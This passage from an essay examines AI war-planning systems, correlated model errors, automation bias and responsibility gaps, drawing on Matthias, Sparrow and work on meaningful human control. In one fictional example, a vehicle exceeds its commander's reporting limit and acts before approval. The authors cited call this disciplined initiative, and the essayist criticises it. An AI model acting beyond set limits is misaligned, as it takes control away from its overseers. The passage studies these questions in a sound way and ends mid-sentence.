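The pattern persists in newer systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. When one model was wrong, a given other model was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. At least two of the three were wrong on 6.8% of the 400 pairs of answers. These figures imply that all three were wrong on 4–5% of the pairs, close to the 5% in the invented example.

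Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models ρ was 0.56, so n_eff = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. More judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Adding weaker models whose errors were different did raise it. A panel of eleven, weak and strong together, counted for 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 93.3% of the three strong models alone.

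Judging pairs of answers is a long way from planning a campaign, and with only two options, any two judges who are wrong must be wrong in the same way. Agreement should work better where there are many ways to be wrong. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, defends consensus on this ground. Liu had four models from different developers answer the same questions separately. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, all four never settled on the same wrong answer. They did so on 4% of olympiad problems, 3% of graduate science questions and 14% of questions in a broad knowledge test. Liu calls this the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors, and gives a formula for it:

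floor = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ]

Here M is the number of models, p is each model's chance of answering a given problem correctly, which varies with difficulty, E is the average over problems, and s is the chance that a model that errs falls for the common misconception. The three systems with a shared blind spot all fail on about 5% of problems. If a system that failed had only a 50% chance of falling for the common misconception, s³ would be 0.125, and all three would agree on the same wrong plan in about 0.6% of cases.

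The consensus check could work well if bad war plans differ from one another, and they might, since there are many ways to lose a battle. But planners trained in the same simulator would tend to exploit the same flaw in it, and planners that learned from the same military histories would have the same gaps in their knowledge. In the road case, three planners might all recommend cutting the power and be right that it wins. If they shared a reward that ignored harm to civilians, none of them would flag that harm.

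Disagreement between models is useful, but it leaves people with the hard job of deciding which answer is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4% of legal questions, at least one of 15 models had the right answer. A majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

That result is awkward for Hill and Blair. If only one planner finds a truly original plan, the consensus check will hold it back and the disagreement will trigger a human review. The reviewer must then judge the kind of plan that, on Hill and Blair's premises, people cannot understand. The checks let such a plan through only if several systems find it separately, which is more likely in chess, where all the systems work from the same exact rules, than in war.

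An army can choose systems that are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the outputs of two models compress together, which indicates how much structure their text has in common. Across 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Their score for shared failure, on which zero means no more than chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Selecting planners this way might reduce shared failures, but even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

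The comparison with artillery is also weak because gunners work with known ballistics, can see where a shell lands, and can correct their next shot. Grant could not send an army to Vicksburg, see how the plan had failed, and send it again with a corrected one.

### The case that command requires understanding

The opposing view draws on exercises at the same War College. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) reject Hill and Blair's suggestion that commanders may become agents of the machine, at least for planning systems built on language models. They rely on the US Army's philosophy of mission command, in which a commander sets out what a force should achieve and lets subordinates decide much of how to achieve it. Mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgement,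 experience and leadership, from the science of control, which covers the procedures and information systems that support command. Wilcox and Metcalf would let AI assist with control but not take over command.

In their view, a good staff officer treats a problem as if its outcome would affect the officer personally. Someone has to brief the plan and bear the consequences, and no one can do that if only the machine has worked through the plan. If the software starts to weaken the staff's understanding of the plan, they should work without the software until they understand the plan again.

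Wilcox and Metcalf's main evidence comes from a wargame on 18 July 2025, held during a course for officers who staff the headquarters of large Army commands. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of problems in earlier experiments. When the organisers allowed its use, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They attribute the delay to anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits what people consider afterwards, and to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence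 shows it is wrong.

In an exercise on 1 July, trainee Army strategists used the AI model Donovan to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They settled on a policy much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But none of them considered Taiwan, and Donovan never prompted them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model cannot reason abductively about anything for which it has no precedent.

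The conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The students missed Taiwan as well, so the exercise shows no difference between the people and the machine, except that the facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf report no comparable group working without AI in either exercise, and they call their own evidence "anecdotal and experiential". GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is well behind the models that Hossain and colleagues tested. The July 18 game shows that intelligent officers can cling to a plan after seeing what is wrong with it, but it does not test the situation that concerns Hill and Blair, because Donovan's plan was neither brilliant nor hard to understand.

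Wilcox and Metcalf also respond to the argument from self-play, arguing that simulations still depend on the data that go into them, so a system that starts with bad data, or none, may learn the wrong lessons however often it practises. This is a better objection than the claim that machines cannot produce anything new, which AlphaGo Zero seems to contradict.

### What happens to judgement that officers do not use

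*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) is about how relying on AI affects officers over a career. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation. He thought this ability was partly innate, but education and practice also develop it. Officers who routinely defer to software get less practice, and may eventually lack the judgement to reject a bad plan.

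Hill and Blair consider a new kind of *coup d'œil*, an intuition about when to trust the machine, but doubt that people can develop it if the machine's ideas are too far beyond human understanding. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that even intuition about ordinary plans needs practice, which is a reason to expect trouble before machines get that far. They also fear an "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who depend on similar systems all miss the same deception. The work on correlated errors makes that fear fairly credible, though none of it involved commanders or an enemy trying to deceive the models.

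Their remedies include written accounts of a commander's reasoning, exercises in which officers practise challenging the machine, and a fallback that works without it. These would take more time in training than in battle, so they partly address Hill and Blair's complaint that scepticism is too slow.

### Trust in people and trust in machines

A defender of Hill and Blair can point out that commanders already act on advice they cannot fully follow. A general does not redo the work of a meteorologist or an intelligence analyst, and a sonar operator relies on software to interpret signals that no person can hear. Mission command deliberately allows subordinates to act in ways that their commander did not foresee and would not have chosen. If commanders had to understand every step, they could not lead large units.

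Wilcox and Metcalf can reply that this trust rests on shared understanding. The subordinate knows what the commander wants, including much that the orders leave out, and will face the consequences. A commander can also ask a subordinate why, and usually expect to hear about any large consequence that the plan omits. A human planner who saw that the plan in the road case depended on civilians blocking a road would probably mention it. Some would not, and officers have concealed worse. But a commander has years of experience with people to help guess what they might leave out, and much less experience with a planner that learned in a simulator.

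Hill and Blair argue that an army should trust machines as it trusts people, on the basis of results. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional scene that shows the danger of this approach. An AI has been right for seven days about cyberattacks and drones threatening North America. It then gives a lieutenant colonel sixty seconds to authorise a strike over the Baltic states that could start a wider war. The week of success inclines her to accept, although it did not test the system on this kind of decision.

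Even a relevant record has to be long to show that a system is reliable. If a system has succeeded ten times out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successes without a failure. An air-defence system can build such a record on a test range, but commanders face decisions like Grant's only a few times in a war, against an enemy who changes tactics in between.

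The argument from speed has a similar problem. It is convincing for incoming missiles, where a person may have seconds to respond, but less so for the operational and strategic decisions that Hill and Blair want AI to shape, where staffs often have hours or days. Targeting falls between the two. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, from October 2026, describes how the Maven Smart System, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets at unprecedented speed during that year's war between the United States and Iran. The article concedes that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at such speeds. It proposes that they redesign that oversight and that allied governments agree beforehand which judgements people should continue to make.

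None of this makes it irrational to accept an unexplained plan. Suppose that a conventional plan has a 60% chance of winning. The unexplained one wins 90% of the time if the simulator is sound, but only 20% if the simulator is wrong about something the plan depends on. If c is the chance that the simulator is wrong in that way, the unexplained plan wins with probability

0.9(1 − c) + 0.2c = 0.9 − 0.7c

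which is above 0.6 as long as c is less than about 43%. A commander who cared only about winning could have serious doubts about the simulator and still be right to accept.

But someone has to estimate c, which is hard without knowing what the plan depends on. In the road case, the staff could not ask whether the simulator modelled the traffic correctly until they learned that the plan works only if the enemy's road is blocked.

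## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

If the staff in the road case could not have known to ask about traffic, it may seem unfair to blame the commander because nobody asked. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this kind of worry into an argument about learning machines in general, and in 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons.

### Matthias and the operating manual

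Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, begins with how people normally assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do when someone uses it correctly, and so transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. An operator who follows the manual can predict the results and is responsible for them. If the machine does something that the manual rules out, the manufacturer is responsible instead. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle, because everyone knows how candles behave. A person who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

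No one can write a complete manual for a machine that keeps learning. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. Some machines change the rules by which they act while they are in use.
3. Neither the maker nor the operator can then predict what such a machine will do, or control it sufficiently.
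4. So for some of what these machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias's first premise is strict, requiring that a person know "the particular facts surrounding his action" to be responsible for it. His second premise is that a machine's rules can change "during the operation of the machine, by the machine itself". He concludes that no one can fairly be held responsible for a growing class of machine actions, though not for all of them. Society could avoid this responsibility gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks that is unrealistic.

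One of his examples is a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it covers, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained after landing.

The planner in the road case fits this argument only in part. It learned in simulation and need not change once a headquarters starts using it, so its makers could have tested the finished version as often as they liked. But Matthias also argues that people lose control of neural networks because a network contains no list of what it has learned. People have to infer what it has learned from its behaviour, and they cannot see what is missing. The planner has this problem too, and testing would reduce it only if someone thought to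 test for harm to civilians.

### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft is working properly and has recognised the surrender, but it attacks anyway, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face one in this case.

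The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sent it into battle accepted the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

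Armies would rather hold the commander responsible, as they do when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still of this kind. He thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does without determining it. He admits that he cannot say exactly what "really choosing" means, which leaves the argument vague at its most important step.

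The remaining candidate is the machine itself. To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires suffering. The suffering must also matter morally, so that people who punished an innocent machine would feel they had wronged it. Such a machine would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier. That would defeat the armies' purpose in wanting these machines, which was to avoid losing soldiers.

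Sparrow uses child soldiers to explain how an agent can be too independent for its commander to be held responsible for its actions, yet not be responsible itself. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but the children do not understand the moral significance of killing. The problem is not that they are unreliable, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

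The comparison with child armies may count against Sparrow's conclusion. He writes that when child armies kill civilians, no one is responsible for the deaths. Most people would surely blame the adults who armed the children, all the more because the children could not be expected to show restraint. Sparrow could reply that the adults are to blame for sending the children, but not for each killing. Even then, the adults would bear a great deal of blame, and an officer who released a weapon that has no moral understanding might deserve something similar.

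To show that autonomous weapons are wrong, the argument also needs the premise that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow thinks an army that fails to meet this requirement treats its enemies like vermin. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were, and courts cannot prosecute war crimes without a culprit. He accepts that occasional accidents may be no one's fault, but thinks it wrong to use a weapon when typically no one is responsible for the deaths it causes. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who took the blame. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, still counts this among the most popular arguments against such weapons in principle.

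### When a person approves the advice

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with machines that act alone, and both give human checking only brief attention. Matthias dismisses it in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He writes that if an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machine. This argument is hasty, because a military staff may want planning software because it produces many options, and still have time to check the best three. His conclusion contains a better argument, that supervision fails when the machine has more information than its supervisor or works too fast for the supervisor to follow.

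Sparrow concedes that human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He expected armies to stop requiring it eventually, because battles would become too fast and enemies would attack the communications link. He also thinks a version of the problem remains even when people make the final decision. For example, if the software that interprets a fighter's sensor data marks a friendly aircraft as hostile and the pilot therefore shoots it down, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame.

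The argument about control is much weaker when a human has to approve the machine's plan. In Sparrow's case, the aircraft makes a choice after the commander's order that leads to the deaths. In the road case, the planner cannot cut the electricity itself, and the commander can refuse the plan and knows exactly what people will be ordered to do. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander meets the control condition even with an autonomous weapon, because the commander could have chosen not to activate it. That seems doubtful for a weapon that then picks its own targets, but convincing for a plan. The comparison with child soldiers is also much weaker here, since the planner is more like a child who suggests a target than one who shoots.

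The remaining argument is about knowledge. The commander knew what the plan ordered and how often it had won in simulation, but did not know that it worked by making civilians flee onto the enemy's road.

A commander who knew the planner's rule and approved the plan would have used civilians as a roadblock. This commander did not know the rule, so no one can fairly make that accusation. But the commander may still have put the residents in danger without taking enough care, because even someone who doesn't know the rule can see that people who lose their electricity in the middle of a battle may come to harm.

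The view that no one is to blame is more plausible in a different case. Suppose the planner had recommended changing a radio transmitter's frequency, and the change had killed hundreds of people through a chain of events that no competent officer could have foreseen. Ignorance would then excuse the commander from nearly all blame, unless approving a plan that no one could explain was already reckless.

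### How much a person has to foresee

Taken literally, Matthias's first premise would excuse too many people. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame. Being able to foresee the kind of harm seems to be enough for blame.

Lawyers disagree about how specific a risk a commander must foresee to count as reckless. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher John Danaher (2017) draws on the work of the legal scholar Neha Jain to discuss two views. One requires the commander to have recognised a risk to a particular, identified group of people, while the other requires only that they recognised a general risk of collateral damage. The second view makes it much easier to blame commanders, perhaps too easy, since every military operation carries some risk to bystanders.

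A workable standard would lie between these two and require that the commander could have foreseen a risk specific enough to act on. "Something might go wrong" is too vague because it gives the staff nothing to check. "The residents may be in danger if they lose power" is specific enough, since the staff could ask where the residents would go and whether the army could keep a safe route open for them.

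Matthias would object that knowing a general risk is not the same as knowing what the machine will do. He writes that if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors and does not help to settle who is responsible. But such figures can tell an army a good deal. Suppose that a planner's advice leads to unexpected civilian deaths in 2% of operations, and that an army uses it in 200. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one such case is

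1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Whoever decided to use the planner across the army could be about 98% sure that it would lead to such deaths, though not in which operation. That person might still be blameless if the planner prevented more deaths than it caused and no safer one was available. But they would have to argue that the risk was worth taking, because they could not honestly claim to have been unaware of it.

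Matthias comes close to accepting this. In another footnote he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers. He also insists that systems which learn by trial and error will inevitably make mistakes, which a maker or a commander can know in advance. So if fair blame requires foresight of the particular error, his argument excuses the drunk driver, but if foresight of the kind of risk is enough, many of the people who build and use learning machines have it.

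Recent restatements apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because its users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. Complete control is a very high standard, and officers do not have it over soldiers or even artillery shells. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) deals more directly with human-machine teams, offering an "impossibility theorem" about governing groups of people and AI agents. The theorem rests on axioms drawn partly from law and institutional design. Such a theorem proves at most that certain requirements conflict, so a critic can still ask whether fair blame needs all of them.

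### Whether punishing a machine would achieve anything

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes Sparrow's claim that punishment is pointless unless the machine can suffer. The essay imagines future robots with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that an action was wrong and how serious it was, and changes how the robot acts in similar situations. The robots would feel no pain, but people could still disable or destroy them in a way that expressed condemnation. The essay calls this "punishment*" because punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone. It might correct the robot, deter others like it, and show the enemy that the army took the deaths seriously. People give similar reasons for punishing one another, and the essay argues that achieving these aims without suffering is better.

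People do seem willing to blame robots. In an experiment that the essay describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game in which participants had to find seven objects, then wrongly insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards 65% of them held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, while no one said the same of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the participants were blaming the wrong party. Armies and manufacturers might welcome the same mistake, because it would direct blame away from them.

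Punishing the planner in the road case would achieve little that repairing it would not. Engineers could retrain it with a reward that counted civilian deaths, without first condemning it. The essay concedes that designers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong. Condemnation might still matter to the victims' families, but the army would show them little respect if it ceremonially deleted a planner and never questioned the people who chose its reward.

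*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold an AI itself accountable when it causes harm and no one can find its owner. That may be useful for software running uncontrolled on the internet, but an AI planner in a military headquarters has a known owner, the army.

### The retribution gap

Even when no one deserves punishment, people may want to punish someone. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But robots lack the mental capacities that make someone deserve punishment, and their makers may not have been malicious, reckless or grossly negligent. The "retribution gap" is Danaher's term for this mismatch between the desire for a deserving culprit and the lack of one.

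Compensation is easier to arrange than fair punishment. An insurance fund can pay the victims, or a law can make manufacturers pay without proof of fault, but neither makes anyone deserve punishment.

Danaher does not object to autonomous robots, and he leaves military cases aside. He accepts that in one sense nothing has gone wrong, since no one who deserves punishment has escaped it. He is concerned about what people will do when they cannot find a culprit. They may punish a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. Companies might design robots to attract blame. In studies that Danaher cites, people held robots more responsible when the robots looked more human, and less responsible when the robots explained what they were doing.

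*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) responds by questioning the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. It classifies them as deontological, meaning they concern duties and what people deserve, whatever the consequences, and argues that such intuitions are open to debunking. But an angry public could still demand a scapegoat for bad reasons, so debunking the intuitions would not remove the danger Danaher describes.

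In the road case, the retribution gap is probably partial. The commander may deserve some blame for failing to ask about the residents, and the designers some for rewarding the machine only for victory. Danaher notes that when many people each contribute a little, their combined blame may not be proportionate to the harm. The families might still demand that a careless commander be punished in proportion to hundreds of deaths.

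### Which gaps the road case opens

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias and Sparrow identified only one of several problems. They call both men "fatalists" for regarding the gap as new and intractable. That is a little unfair to Matthias, who ends by calling for changes in moral practice and the law. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that similar gaps existed before learning machines, since a large bureaucracy can divide a decision among so many people that none is clearly to blame.

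Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with a culpability gap, in which something goes badly wrong and everyone involved has a good excuse. The road case is only partly an example, because the commander has a good excuse for not knowing that the plan would use civilians as a roadblock, but a weaker one for not considering that they might be in danger.

A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own actions to others, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient what an AI-assisted diagnosis is based on. The road case clearly creates this gap, because the commander can say how often the plan won in simulation but not why it won. Sparrow thinks relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and the reasons for it. When a commander approves an opaque plan, relatives can be told who approved it but only some of the reasons.

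Public bodies also have a duty to explain themselves to a forum such as a court or a parliament, and when they cannot, there is a public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this gap partly to governments buying software from private companies, which may refuse to disclose how it works. The road case does not specify who built the planner. If a contractor kept the reward and the simulator secret, investigators might never learn that the reward did not account for civilians. They could find this out if the army had the records, even though no one could explain why the planner chose that district.

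The active responsibility gap arises before anyone is hurt, when the people who design or use an AI system do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must obey international law but use an AI weapon illegally because they are badly trained or under pressure from their superiors. In the road case, the designers may have assumed that the staff would think about civilians, while the staff assumed that the planner already took them into account. This gap has little to do with how the planner learned. An army could close it by making one officer responsible for asking what each plan would do to the people living there. This fits the claim in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) that accountability gaps come from the choices of institutions and not from the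 technology.

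## The view that people remain responsible

An army that makes one officer check how each plan would affect local residents has decided in advance who will answer for those effects. Many philosophers and military writers think armies can always avoid a responsibility gap through arrangements like this. They disagree about who is responsible and for what. In the road case, someone might have to answer for the deaths, for relying on the planner, or for failing to test it, and these could be different people.

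### The chain of command

Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the way armies already divide responsibility is enough to answer Sparrow. People at each level of a military hierarchy have their own decisions to make and set limits on what those below them may do. If an autonomous weapon works within the hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors are responsible for what it does. By the same reasoning, the commander in the road case shares responsibility for the deaths with the superiors who issued the planner and the people who built it.

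Sparrow, whose example was child soldiers, would object that a commander is not responsible for fighters who make their own choices. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that there can be a gap in responsibility when the killer is nearly a full moral agent. In 1993, for example, two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. But nobody had armed those boys and sent them out, whereas Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, did arm children. Simpson and Müller hold him and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. They don't think this depends on how evil Kony's aims were. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent even if the journey is innocent.

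A different worry is that so many people contribute to an attack that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that counts 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack.

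*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* explains that, under US Navy regulations, a captain is still accountable if her ship negligently hits another while she is asleep. The navy relieves her of command because she should have built a crew that could act responsibly without her. This settles who is accountable, but it does not show that she deserves blame, since she might have trained her crew very well.

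### A tolerated rate of failure

Simpson and Müller treat weapons as engineered systems, like bridges. Someone has to decide what a bridge must withstand, considering the cost of building it, its value, the harm if it fails and who would suffer that harm. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. The engineer must build to that level, an official must inspect the work and drivers must obey the posted limits. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls in a flood expected once in 300 years, there may be no one to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could have done more good elsewhere.

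With some products, a single failure reveals very little. Suppose regulators accept that the malaria drug mefloquine will make 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is worse than it should be. The company that sells it is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it is not to blame for selling a drug that is worth having.

For autonomous weapons, public authorities would have to set the tolerance level, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was approved for. Each would be to blame for failing in their own task. But Simpson and Müller concede that if everyone did their job and the weapon still attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, no one would be to blame for those deaths, provided the tolerance level was justified.

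It may seem unfair that a country can protect its own soldiers by exposing the enemy's civilians to a new danger. Simpson and Müller respond with an example about risk. In a population of 20 million, each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 people will die. A government could reduce that number in several ways:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
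| Reduction for most, increase for some | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |

The policy that increases the risk for some saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before. The unequal reduction leaves everyone safer. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could reduce risk unequally in this way, with no risk to one side's soldiers and less risk to the other side's civilians than a human army would pose. The right comparison is with a war fought by people, not with peace. Villagers below a dam should likewise compare the chance that it will burst with the floods it prevents.

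This gives them two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technically feasible. They admit that experts disagree about whether the first condition is likely to be met. That condition is also hard to check, because an army has few chances to test campaign plans in real wars.

In the road case, nobody set a tolerance level for civilian deaths. The standard of 90 wins in 100 simulated battles covered only avoiding defeat. Whoever cleared the planner for use is to blame for not requiring a standard for civilian harm. The engineers may not be to blame if they met the standard they were given and had no reason to think it too low. The commander would be to blame for using the planner outside its approved conditions. The army could not excuse these deaths as part of a tolerated failure rate, because the designers could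 have made them less likely by changing the reward.

### Control before use

Setting a standard in advance is one way to control a machine that no one will supervise later. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, as opposed to real-time control, in which a person intervenes as the moral problem arises. Prior control gives people time to think, but they know less about the situation, perhaps much less, than they would in real time, when they may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues would make as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and keep real-time control for late adjustments.

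A machine can act unsupervised without making moral decisions itself, though some critics disagree. The people who launch a guided torpedo, for example, have already decided what it should hit. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound is a little harder to judge. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is harder still, because its makers have left it to apply a vague description. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary and that experts will have to judge.

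In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler puts more weight on prior control. He argues that commanders exercise control through testing, legal review, operational limits and the decision to activate a system. He calls the idea of stopping a weapon in mid-flight a fantasy.

On this view, the people who tested the planner in the road case are responsible for failing to test how its plans would affect civilians. They could have barred it from recommending power cuts unless the staff had a plan for the residents. But they could set that limit only if someone had thought of the danger, and a planner that produces unexpected strategies will also create dangers that no one foresaw. This is a good reason to limit the kinds of harm a plan may cause as well as the methods it may use.

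### Meaningful human control

Prior and real-time control are both ways to achieve meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to answer for what it does. The phrase became popular in debates about autonomous weapons, but it has no agreed exact definition. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws four common elements from earlier work. Operators need training and clear information. They also need the means and the time to intervene. Thorough tests must show that the system is predictable and reliable. Someone must be accountable at every stage, from the system's conception to retirement.

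The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a more exact form in 2018, with two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

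A system could meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and an officer's approval of everything it proposes does not guarantee that it meets either.

The planner in the road case fails the tracking condition, because the number of civilians who would die made no difference to how it ranked a winning plan. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because nobody understood both the training and the district. The designers had never heard of the district, and the commander did not know what the training had left out. Someone may still be responsible, because someone decided to put into service a planner that met neither condition.

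Testers can check whether an opaque planner tracks reasons by changing one fact and seeing what happens. If the planner ranks a plan just as highly after they add 2,000 civilians to its path, it is not tracking the reason to spare them. Passing such a test would prove less than failing it, since the planner might still behave differently in situations that nobody tried.

Van Diggelen and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which people must make every moral decision. They define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values. This definition seems too broad to be useful to an army, since even software that labels a contact as friendly or hostile can affect who lives. Taken literally, the standard would rule out most of the decision-support systems that armies now want.

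### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong goal for machines that an army wants to act on their own. Direct oversight requires a radio link that an enemy will try to cut, and it takes up the time that a faster machine saves. They instead propose "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. The commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to proceed. They take the phrase from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed instructions modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

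They illustrate the idea with a fictional uncrewed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses one with partial cover and asks to be told of any detour that would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the report partway through the detour and approves.

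Hepworth and colleagues see this as the disciplined initiative that a good human subordinate would show. But the commander's approval came after the vehicle had exceeded its limit, and would have been little use as control if the soldier had died on the way. The commander did control the decision to send the vehicle and its initial instructions. The example is also an easy one, because the machine has a clear goal and an obvious reason for the detour. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust does not carry over to machines, since a vehicle cannot trust its commander even if the commander has confidence in it.

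Under meaningful human command, the commander in the road case would be responsible for saying what counts as an acceptable victory. An instruction to report any plan that depended on civilians moving would have covered the danger. But the planner could have followed that instruction only if it represented the dependency in a form it could report. The people who certified the planner would therefore have to answer for whether it could follow such instructions. Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to rest with the military unit as a whole, which would bring back the problem of many hands unless the unit also recorded who decided what.

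### Handlers and working animals

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should think of themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems, much as they are handlers of combat dogs. An army can use a dog responsibly without knowing what the dog is thinking. Even a well-trained, highly reliable dog can do something unexpected. The handler knows this and decides when to let the dog off the leash, so the handler is responsible for what the dog does.

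The comparison also applies to training. A hunting dog and a guide dog may both fetch an object on command, but the hunting dog will bolt after it while the guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Someone who saw only the result might think the dogs were interchangeable. Wood therefore wants handlers to work with an AI system throughout its life. They would learn what data it was trained on, try to trick or break it, judge whether to use it in the field, and help technicians find out afterwards what went wrong. He thinks this familiarity matters more than transparency.

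The analogy breaks down in several places, most of which Wood points out himself:

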